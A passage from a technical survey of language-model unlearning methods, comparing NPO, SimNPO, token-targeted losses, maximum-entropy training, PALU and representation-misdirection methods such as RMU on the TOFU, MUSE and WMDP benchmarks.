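A ratio of $10^{-20}$ is possible because $p$ is the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the model halves the probability of every token in a 20-token answer, the ratio is about one in a million. If it cuts each token's probability to a tenth, the ratio is $10^{-20}$. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ therefore slows the training considerably, although the second and third rows make the effect look small. At $\beta = 1$, the push would almost stop before the model had changed much.

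### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that the weight slows the divergence in a much simpler model, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Their forget set has $n$ examples, no more than the number of weights in the model. They also assume that the input vectors are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a small constant divided by $n$. A step on one example then barely affects the others. They measure the distance from the starting model by how much its logits on the forget set have changed. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and leaving out constant factors, the distance grows as

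$$\text{GA: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\right)$$

NPO multiplies gradient ascent's roughly constant step by the weight, which shrinks exponentially as the correct class's logit falls. If $b$ is the change in the logit so far, it approximately follows the equation $b'(t) = -k\,e^{\beta b}$ for some constant $k$, and the solution is

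$$b(t) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta k t)$$

With both constants set to 1, the logit has fallen by about 6.9 at $t = 1{,}000$ and by 9.2 at $t = 10{,}000$. At constant speed, it would have fallen by 1,000 and 10,000.

The theorem doesn't carry over to language models, because their outputs are not a fixed weighted sum of input features and their training examples are far from orthogonal. The answers about Oduya and Renck, for example, share most of their grammar. The distance is also measured only on the forget set, so the result doesn't extend to the answers about Renck. The theorem also doesn't show that NPO ends up near the retrained model. It shows only that the model drifts slowly, which gives the developer more time to stop.

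In a small synthetic experiment, where retraining took little compute, Zhang and colleagues could also check the retained data. They generated 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, and compared each unlearned classifier with a retrained one over 2,000 steps. Most methods came close to the retrained classifier on the forget set. On the retained data, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained classifier even with a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then levelled off.

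### The 2024 experiments on TOFU

The main experiment used five random seeds and the TOFU set-up in which gradient ascent collapsed (Llama-2-7B-chat, ten epochs). Zhang and colleagues counted a removal as successful if its forget quality, a p-value, exceeded 0.05. On the 1% task, three variants of NPO scored close to 1, and some older methods also passed. Only NPO-based methods passed the 5% task. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass while largely preserving the model's utility.

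Under NPO, forget quality also plateaued after several epochs instead of crashing as it did under gradient ascent. The stopping point therefore matters less, although the comparison still used each method's best epoch.

Unexpectedly, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 on the 10% task improved forget quality as well as utility, though raising it from 2 to 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it, as the retrained model tends to do. For the same reason, they advise against moving the model's predictions on the forget set as far as possible from the original ones.

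They then tested NPO with a retain loss on larger forgetting tasks. It still passed when the task was to forget 20% or 30% of the authors, but at 50% its forget quality fell to about 0.001. After they raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for a 90% task, it passed both with a utility above 0.55. For all these larger tasks, they computed forget quality only on the authors in the standard 10% task, because TOFU supplied the paraphrased and false answers for those. The 90% result therefore measures forgetting for only some of the removed authors, though no earlier method had come close to it.

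These results are from 2024 and concern a single removal each, and NPO works less well when removal requests are repeated. Even for a single removal, the utility score doesn't reflect all of the damage. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran NPO with a retain loss on the 5% task. Forget quality was 0.79, and utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. But the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones about retained fictitious authors, such as Tobias Renck, fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Scores on real authors and world facts hardly fell, and some rose, which kept the combined utility score up. Some of the model's sentences also contained stray German words such as "Hinweis", and others were repetitive.

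### SimNPO and the bias of the reference model

Fan and colleagues trace part of NPO's trouble to $p_{\text{ref}}$. The ratio measures how far an answer's probability has fallen, but not how high it still is. Suppose the model now gives two forget-set answers the same probability of 0.01, but originally gave one 0.9, because it had memorized it, and the other only 0.02. At $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.02 on the memorized answer and 0.67 on the other, so most of the remaining unlearning update goes to the answer that requires little unlearning. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.78 and 0.97, so the same bias is milder.

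To test this, Fan and colleagues split TOFU's 5% forget set in two and fine-tuned a model on the retained authors and only the first half. They then unlearned both halves. With NPO, forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never trained on and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. NPO therefore failed on the data that most needs forgetting, though an ordinary forget set is unlikely to be so uneven.

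Another problem is that NPO behaves like gradient ascent at the start of training. The unlearned model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the weight is close to 1 on every example, whether easy or hard to forget. Fan and colleagues found that NPO lost more utility in the early epochs than their own method did.

That method, SimNPO, removes the reference model. They considered simply deleting $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the weight, but this would make the weight constant and bring back gradient ascent. Instead they borrowed a form of preference training called SimPO, which divides an answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$ in tokens:

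$$\ell_f^{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\bar p^{\,\beta}\right), \qquad \bar p = p^{1/|y|}$$

The quantity $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (The full loss has an optional margin, which Fan and colleagues set to zero by default because a larger one cost utility.) The gradient is again that of gradient ascent times a weight:

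$$W' = \frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

The first factor depends on the answer's current probability, regardless of its initial probability. With $\beta = 2.5$, the factor is 0.87 when the average token probability $\bar p$ is 0.9, 0.30 at 0.5 and 0.006 at 0.1. Values of $\beta$ are larger than in NPO because averaging over tokens keeps $\bar p$ from becoming tiny.

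Dividing by length is meant to correct a second imbalance. NPO adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, so a long answer receives a larger total push than a short one. Fan and colleagues roughly estimate that NPO forgets long answers faster, while SimNPO takes about the same number of steps for any length. Their formula gives this result only while $\beta$ times the length is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, it implies that NPO forgets a 60-token answer more slowly than a 20-token one. In their TOFU test, NPO had lower forget quality on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81), but this is weak evidence because both values are far above 0.05.

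Similarly, the headline gain on TOFU's 5% task, from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99 with SimNPO, means little, because neither model was distinguishable from the retrained model in the statistical test. The split forget set gives better evidence. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves and kept a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO. On the 10% task, SimNPO kept the original model's utility of 0.62, while NPO's fell to 0.55. After unlearning the Harry Potter books in MUSE, SimNPO scored 48 on retained knowledge and NPO scored 24, compared with 67 for the original model.

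The advantage does not hold everywhere. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) found that SimNPO with a retain loss caused little forgetting on MUSE's news articles. The verbatim copying score fell only from 56 to 35, and the model kept almost as strong a trace of the training data as the original. Fan and colleagues had reported a copying score of about 2 on the same task. Both groups used Llama-2-7B, so the difference probably comes from tuning. Fan and colleagues concede that SimNPO still works by driving the model away from its trained state, which inevitably reduces its utility somewhat. They found this loss most evident when removing hazardous knowledge.

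### Forgetting only the words that matter

Both NPO and SimNPO apply one weight to a whole answer, so, like gradient ascent, they also lower the probability of ordinary words like "Her mother was a". Several newer methods are designed to apply the forget loss only to the informative words.

Zhou and colleagues find these words with either ChatGPT or DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. They ask ChatGPT to mark the words directly. In the TOFU answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", it marks only the place. With DistilBERT, they hide each word in turn and count it as general if the model guesses it correctly from the context. ChatGPT gave the better balance on TOFU, but the Harry Potter text was too long for it to process.

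Applying NPO only to the informative words did not preserve the model's utility. On the 5% task, in runs that seem to have used no retain loss, this restricted version cut Zhou and colleagues' utility score by 74%, from 0.76 to about 0.2, while ordinary NPO cut it to 0.11. The model also got worse at the general words, although the forget loss no longer included them, because it uses the same weights for all words. Adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the general words slowed the decline but did not stop it.

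They blame the rest on the softmax function, because a model can also make "lighthouse" less likely by raising the logits of other words, which disturbs predictions elsewhere. Their own method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), therefore replaces the probability ratio with a difference of logits. If $\hat y$ are the informative tokens, and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ and $z_i$ are the original and current logits of the $i$-th one, the loss is

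$$\ell_f^{\text{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\big)\right)$$

In principle, a model could satisfy this loss by lowering every logit equally, which would leave all probabilities unchanged, but this didn't happen in the experiments. On the 10% task, Zhou and colleagues report that TPO had the highest forget quality of any method they tested and kept about 70% of utility. On the Harry Potter books, however, SimNPO preserved more of the knowledge meant to be retained when both methods had a retain loss, scoring 53 against TPO's 40. Despite its name, TPO is untargeted in the sense used here, because it picks which words to suppress but doesn't specify a new answer.

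Asking an outside model to mark private information can itself raise privacy problems, so other researchers use the model being unlearned to identify the informative words. One option is to compute NPO's weight separately for each token, a variant that Wang and colleagues introduced alongside the G-effect. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared such weights with annotations of the key words in TOFU's answers, measuring how often a weighting ranks a random informative token above a random structural one. Token-level NPO did no better than chance (50%). Its weights all stay close to 1, so it treats all tokens almost equally.

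Koh and colleagues instead use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After "Her mother was", few words are as likely as "a", but many occupations could follow "a". In the same test, entropy beat every other weighting by at least 0.06 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The best method based only on the probability of the correct token scored 0.66. Many informative tokens in a memorized answer already have a high probability, so that probability alone doesn't separate them well from words like "the".

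Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start from the retain loss. A model can lose "lighthouse" in an answer about Oduya and still do well on everyone else, but a model that can no longer produce "was" after "Her mother" will also fail on Renck. For a set $A$ of forget-set tokens, they define the conflict with retention as

$$\kappa(A)=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^{*}+\sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\big)\Big]$$

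where $R$ is the retain loss, $R^{*}$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^{\,i}$ the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can take. The conflict is small if some model can forget the tokens in $A$ and still do nearly as well as possible on the retain set. The definition needs a forget loss with a floor, which rules out plain gradient ascent.

Computing this for every token would require a separate optimization each time, so Yüce and colleagues instead train a small scorer alongside the model. It takes the hidden state at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1, initially one half. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, with a penalty that keeps the average weight near a chosen budget. They prove that the underlying optimization finds exactly the right tokens if the budget is correct and the two kinds of token differ enough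 in their conflict. The proof applies to a perfect solution, which real training may not reach. Adding the learned weights to NPO, SimNPO and DPO improved the balance between forgetting and retention for all three.

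## Untargeted unlearning by maximum entropy

Maximum entropy (ME) trains the model to assign equal probability to every token on forget-set text. Yuan and colleagues adopted it because they doubted the usual aim of gradient ascent and NPO, which is to approximate the retrained model.

### The case against imitating the retrained model

Yuan and colleagues draw their evidence from TOFU's stand-in for the retrained model. One fictitious author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother. The stand-in, which had never seen these facts, answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the stand-in's answers to the forget-set questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the reference; an admission of ignorance did not. GPT-4o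 judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations.

Yuan and colleagues see a legal risk in this, because someone who requests erasure and then gets a false answer about themselves cannot tell whether the unlearning caused it or the model would have made it up anyway.

The counter-argument from the first section is that a model that never saw the data has to guess. Guessing also explains the stand-in's average ROUGE overlap of 0.4082 with the true answers. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.414 for a much smaller retrained model on the 1% task, so the figure is not specific to one model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that some correct next-token predictions need no memorization, because tokens such as "was" and "a" are common enough to guess. Even a fully correct answer can be a guess. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked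 MUSE's retrained model which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and at least one of 64 sampled answers gave the right number, 669.

The 74% may also overstate how often a real retrained chatbot would invent facts. TOFU's stand-in for such a chatbot was fine-tuned on thousands of mostly confident answers about other fictional authors, which probably trained it to answer such questions confidently.

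### The loss and its limits

Yuan and colleagues chose a different model to imitate: one with random weights, before any training. It knows nothing about Maren Oduya, and they take its next-token predictions to be uniform. Let $x'$ be a question followed by its answer, with $T$ tokens in total. If $P_t$ is the model's predicted distribution for the $t$-th token and $\mathcal{U}_K$ the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the forget loss is

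$$\ell_f^{\text{ME}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U}_K\big)$$

Each uniform probability is $1/K$, and the probabilities in $P_t$ add up to 1, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U}_K\big)=\sum_{j}P_t(j)\log\frac{P_t(j)}{1/K}=\sum_j P_t(j)\log P_t(j)+\log K=\log K-H(P_t)$$

where $H(P_t)$ is the entropy of the prediction. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the entropy. Entropy lies between 0, when the model is certain of one token, and $\log K$, when all tokens are equally likely, so the loss also lies between 0 and $\log K$. For Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the upper limit is about 10.4. The order of the two distributions matters here too. With the uniform distribution first, the divergence would grow without limit as any token's probability approached zero.

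Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The entropy is

$$-0.7\log 0.7-3\times 0.1\log 0.1\approx 0.94$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum is $\log 4\approx 1.39$, so the loss is about 0.45.

The derivative with respect to a token's logit shows how training changes this prediction:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j}=P(j)\big(\log P(j)+H(P)\big)$$

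This derivative is 0.41 for "lighthouse" and −0.14 for each of the others. A training step moves against the derivative, so it lowers the logit of "lighthouse" and raises the other three equally. Once the prediction is uniform, every derivative is zero and the loss no longer changes the logits. Gradient ascent would still push the logit of "lighthouse" down at that point, with a strength of 0.75.

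The formula also doesn't use the correct token. If the model gave "schoolteacher" the 0.7, the loss would be the same, and training would flatten that prediction too. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, penalize only the recorded answer.

### The retain loss and the ablations

For the retain loss, Yuan and colleagues use cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\ell_f^{\text{ME}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

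They call the combination ME+GD. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting, so it corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in the common objective. They set it to 0.1 for single removals on TOFU, 0.5 for real people and 1 for successive removals.

They tested the method's sensitivity to $\alpha$ by varying it on all three TOFU tasks and measuring forget efficacy. This score is 1 minus the average of five forget-set scores: ROUGE, the probability of the true answer, the truth ratio, similarity in meaning to the original output, and factual agreement with the true answer. Forget efficacy was low when $\alpha$ was very small and levelled off once $\alpha$ reached 0.1. Model utility barely changed, except for a slight drop on the 1% task when $\alpha$ was too large. Training for ten epochs instead of five did not reduce utility, so the choice of when to stop training matters much less for ME+GD than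 for gradient ascent.

The type of retain loss mattered more. Replacing cross-entropy with a KL term on the 1% task raised forget efficacy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered utility from 0.73 to 0.51. On the 10% task, the same change lowered utility from 0.74 to 0.64 and raised forget efficacy by a similarly small amount.

Most unlearning methods apply the forget loss only to the answer, but ME+GD applies it to the question as well. The model therefore learns to make uncertain predictions partway through a question such as "What did Maren Oduya's mother do for a living?" When Yuan and colleagues left the questions out of the loss, performance on the retained authors became less stable. They do not explain this result, though one might expect the opposite, since questions about retained authors such as Tobias Renck use many of the same words.

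### What a near-uniform prediction produces

When a prediction is almost flat, random sampling can return nearly any token in the vocabulary. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, tiny differences in probability determine the choice, and the model can keep repeating one token.

Yuan and colleagues printed the model's answers to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents after each epoch on the 10% task. After the first epoch, the model still repeated the true answer word for word. After the second, it produced fragments such as "governMENT", "ERROR" and "asdfghjkl", and after later epochs, scraps of several languages and alphabets. On another forget-set question, the unlearned model repeated a single Cyrillic letter hundreds of times. A randomly initialized model, included for comparison, repeated the Portuguese word "depois". The unlearned model could still name a retained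 author from Kingston, Jamaica. In their tests, ME+GD balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or NPO, but the resulting model outputs gibberish instead of a statement that it lacks the knowledge.

These samples also illustrate that forget quality does not measure readability. The score was 0.29 after the second epoch, well above the pass mark of 0.05, but practically zero after every other epoch. Yet the passing model's output was about as unreadable as that of the later models that failed. The score fell after its peak for the same reason as under gradient ascent.

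Yuan and colleagues say NPO has the opposite problem, insufficient unlearning. After nine epochs on the 1% task, its forget quality was 0.92, but 27.5% of its answers still implied the true ones. However, its ROUGE overlap was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.414 that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured for a retrained model, so NPO might have done well by the classical standard. To decide, we would need to know what percentage of the retrained model's answers imply the true ones.

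Flat predictions also carry the privacy risk of over-unlearning described earlier. A uniform prediction over 32,000 tokens gives every token a loss of 10.4, even an easily predicted word such as "was".

### Stopping short of uniform

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues object that the ME loss keeps pushing on tokens whose predictions are already close to uniform, which needlessly disturbs weights that retained knowledge also uses. Their clamped version stops at a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the maximum entropy:

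$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log K-H(P_t)\big)$$

If $\tau$ were 0.6 and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, training on a token would stop once the prediction was as spread out as a uniform distribution over about 500 tokens. The gradient of the ordinary ME loss also shrinks near the uniform distribution, so little effort is wasted on each token. The more important difference is that the clamped loss lets training stop at a less uniform prediction.

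BLADE combines this loss with a procedure that repairs damage to retained knowledge before each forgetting step. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues scored it by the harmonic mean of utility, 1 minus the probability of the true answer, and 1 minus ROUGE. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on all three TOFU tasks. The strongest competing method, PDU, also flattens the model's logits and automatically adjusts the weight of the retain loss. It scored between 0.69 and 0.80 on the same tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PDU was slightly ahead of BLADE on the 5% and 10% tasks.

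The retrained model scored only 0.655 on the 1% task, because its guesses overlap with the true answers. A higher score therefore means less disclosure, but it can also mean less resemblance to the retrained model. The comparison also omitted ME+GD as a baseline, so it cannot show how much the clamp contributes.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) raises entropy for a different reason. It treats higher entropy as a sign that a model never learned a fact, and reports that entropy separated memorized from fictitious knowledge more consistently than the other measures it tested. Its method raises entropy only at the tokens that carry the knowledge.

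### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) narrows the loss further. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, start from the problem that gradient ascent can suppress a word but make its synonym more likely. Suppose the model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.90 and "beacon" 0.08. If training removes "lighthouse" and the other tokens share its probability in proportion to their own, "beacon" rises to 0.80, and the output still reveals the fact. The squeezing effect described earlier would raise "beacon" even more.

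PALU works in three steps:

1. A language model marks the sensitive words in each answer, as in TPO. Only the first three tokens of each sensitive passage receive the forget loss.
2. At each of these positions, PALU takes the $k = 5{,}000$ tokens that the original model ranked highest and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$.
3. A KL term keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to the original ones. The remaining sensitive tokens receive no loss of their own.

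The forget loss at a chosen position $t$ is

$$\ell_t^{\text{PALU}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in V_k}\big(z_{t,j}-c\big)^2$$

where $V_k$ is the set of 5,000 tokens and $c$ is the average of all the model's current logits. Equal logits give equal probabilities, so "lighthouse" and "beacon" end up about equally likely. Because $c$ is far below their original logits, both also become less likely overall.

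Zhai and colleagues tested PALU on TOFU's 5% task:

| Model | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Utility, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.627 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.592 | 0.63 | 0.601 |
| TPO | 0.63 | 0.586 | 0.72 | 0.592 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.52 | 0.571 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.624 | 0.92 | 0.616 |

PALU's gain in forget quality over NPO and TPO means little, since all three score far above 0.05. Its gain in utility is clearer, especially on Llama-2-7B, where it almost matched the retrained model.

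On MUSE's news articles, PALU cut the verbatim copying score from 0.58 to 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the retrained model. The score for retained knowledge also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47. On the Harry Potter books, the copying score fell from nearly 1 to 0.21 and the retained knowledge score from 0.69 to 0.62.

In the ablations, flattening only the most likely token destroyed the model's utility, while results levelled off at around 5,000 tokens. Targeting the first three sensitive tokens gave a forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for three random tokens. Zhai and colleagues also tried a uniform target for $c$ and found it too strict. This counts against ME's target, although they did not test ME+GD itself. They call entropy maximization over the whole vocabulary computationally prohibitive. This seems exaggerated, because Yuan and colleagues ran it on two 40-gigabyte GPUs.

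PALU's answers are mostly readable because it leaves ordinary words alone, but this also allows invented facts to return. Asked for the name of an author born in New York City in 1936, the retrained model answered "John Kent Bradley" and PALU answered "Aurelia Skipworth". The correct name was Edward Patrick Sullivan. Yuan and colleagues chose an entropy loss to avoid false biographies, but PALU, which also uses one, still produces them. Some of its answers are also odd, such as one that says an author's father "was a everybody's friend".

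It can also over-unlearn. Zhai and colleagues used a test for detecting training text by its low loss. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means that the forgotten text tends to have higher loss than unseen text. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU scored 0.14 and the retrained model scored 0.36.

### Lowering entropy instead

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) takes the opposite approach and makes the model more certain on the forget set. Researchers usually test unlearning by taking the most likely token at each step, but deployed chatbots often sample. Suppose an unlearned model gives "schoolteacher" a probability of 0.7 and "lighthouse" 0.1. The standard test shows only "schoolteacher", but a user who samples ten times has a 65% chance of seeing "lighthouse" at least once. If training lowers the probability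 of "lighthouse" to 0.01, that chance falls to about 10%.

Their method adds two entropy terms to an existing unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, such as NPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\bar H]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[\bar H]$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions. The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, so training lowers entropy on the forget set. The weight $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative to keep answers to other questions varied. When the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9, the software stops sampling and takes the most likely token each time.

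Scholten and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model. As $\lambda_f$ increased, the variation in ROUGE between sampled answers to forget-set questions fell towards zero. Raising $\lambda_f$ from 0 to 1 changed utility from 0.503 to 0.492 on the 10% task and to 0.469 on the 5% task. With a negative $\lambda_r$, answers about real authors and world facts varied more than with NPO alone. Reisizadeh and colleagues object to making the model more deterministic. They argue that good unlearning should keep the model's answers varied while never producing the sensitive tokens.

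The entropy term also reinforces the most likely answer whether or not it is safe. If "lighthouse" is still the most likely token, lowering entropy makes the leak more likely. The method therefore depends on NPO to make another answer the most likely first. It suits a system that must reply in fluent sentences and whose most likely answer the developer has already checked. If that answer is false, the model will give it to almost everyone who asks.

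Maximum entropy guards against repeated sampling by spreading probability across so many tokens that each one is unlikely. If the prediction is uniform over 32,000 tokens, ten samples of the next token have about a 0.03% chance of including "lighthouse". Maximum entropy makes more sense when even a plausible guess would do harm, as with a private person's biography, and when unreadable output is acceptable or another part of the system can replace it before the user sees it.

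## Untargeted unlearning by misaligning internal representations

Representation misalignment computes the forget loss from the model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Zephyr-7B, a chat model that many of these experiments use. Each layer updates one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, by adding to it, and passes the result to the next layer. The model converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer.

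When a user asks about Maren Oduya's mother, the early layers might build states that identify Oduya, and later layers depend on those states to produce "lighthouse". If training spoils the early states, the later layers fail to produce the answer even though their weights have not changed.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark. The developer first chooses a layer, usually an early one, and draws a random vector $u$. Its entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the vector has length 1, and it stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying $u$ by a constant $c$ gives the target. If $h_t(x;\theta)$ is the state of the $t$-th token at the chosen layer, and the text has $T$ tokens, the forget loss is

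$$\ell_f^{\text{RMU}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t(x;\theta)-c\,u\big\|_2^2$$

The retain loss holds the states for retained text to those of the original model:

$$\ell_r^{\text{RMU}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t(x;\theta)-h_t(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\|_2^2$$

If a state has only two entries, (2, 1), and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, then the target is (6, 8) and the forget loss is $4^2+7^2=65$. The loss pulls the state straight towards the target, more weakly as it gets closer. Because the forget loss cannot fall below zero, RMU does not keep pushing indefinitely as gradient ascent does. Every token has the same target, so training moves the state for "the" in a virology paper towards the same point as the state for "virus".

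Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within those layers, they change only the feed-forward blocks, which they believe store the model's knowledge. For Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7, so the weights after layer 7 don't change.

### Why the later layers fail

Li and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the length of the states. On hazardous biology text, the states of a 34-billion-parameter model grew much longer after about 200 training steps, and longer states are hard for later layers to process. An earlier version of the method steered states towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Further tests showed that the greater length caused the forgetting, not that direction, so they switched to a random vector.

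Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, look instead at what happens when all the states become alike. If RMU succeeds, every forget-text state is $cu+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after the chosen one and $W$ for the matrix that turns the last state into logits. Then

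$$\text{logits}\;\approx\;W g(cu)+W\,\nabla g(cu)\,\epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every forget-set prompt, so a question about anthrax and one about influenza produce nearly the same logits, apart from noise. Dang and colleagues argue that this randomness lowers the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. However, the constant term could strongly favour a few tokens, so the formula does not show that the probabilities become flat. When Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with an automated jailbreak, it printed "A More" line after line, which would fit a constant term that favours a few tokens.

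### The original results on WMDP

In the original 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues trained three open models to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The biology forget set was a collection of PubMed papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity set was GitHub text found by keyword and filtered with a language model. They did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the models' general ability.

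| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Random guessing scores 25%. Three older methods forgot less on Zephyr-7B and cost between 7 and 17 points of MMLU.

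The MMLU average hides damage to knowledge close to the forgotten subjects. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on computer security, but only by about 5 points on college biology. The retain set was Wikitext, which does little to distinguish hazardous virology from harmless virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text. When the two were similar, training on the retain text could restore what the model was supposed to lose.

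Li and colleagues also checked whether RMU had merely hidden the knowledge. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the hidden states, did only slightly better than chance, but fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set brought the knowledge back. They concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

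RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B.

### Scaling the target to each state

The right value of $c$ varies widely between models. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the two larger models. Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss does not converge if the states are longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and late layers. With $c=6.5$, a state of length 2 has to become more than three times as long, but a state of length 40 has to shrink, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Dang and colleagues also found that deeper layers are less sensitive to a given amount of noise, so unlearning there needs a larger disturbance.

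Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the constant with a multiple of the original state's length:

$$\text{target}=\beta\,\big\|h_t(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\|\,u$$

If $\beta$ is 5, the state of length 2 has a target of length 10, and the state of length 40 has a target of length 200. Dang and colleagues report that this scaling makes unlearning effective at most layers without extra computation.

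Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, reran both methods on Zephyr-7B. Adaptive RMU produced slightly more forgetting than RMU (average WMDP accuracy of 26.0% versus 28.4%) but preserved less general knowledge (MMLU accuracy of 55.0% versus 56.9%).

### Rerouting states by their angle

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped both $c$ and the random vector. They found that $c$ needed extensive tuning and that a random target was neither necessary nor the best choice. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), uses the cosine similarity between the new state and the original one. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the same notation, the loss is

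$$\ell_f^{\text{RR}}=\max\Big(0,\;\cos\big(h(x;\theta),\,h(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

At the start, the two states are identical and the loss is 1. Once they are at right angles, the loss is zero and no longer drives them apart. Without the maximum, it would keep doing so until they pointed in opposite directions. The weight of the retain loss starts at zero and rises during training until it equals that of the rerouting loss.

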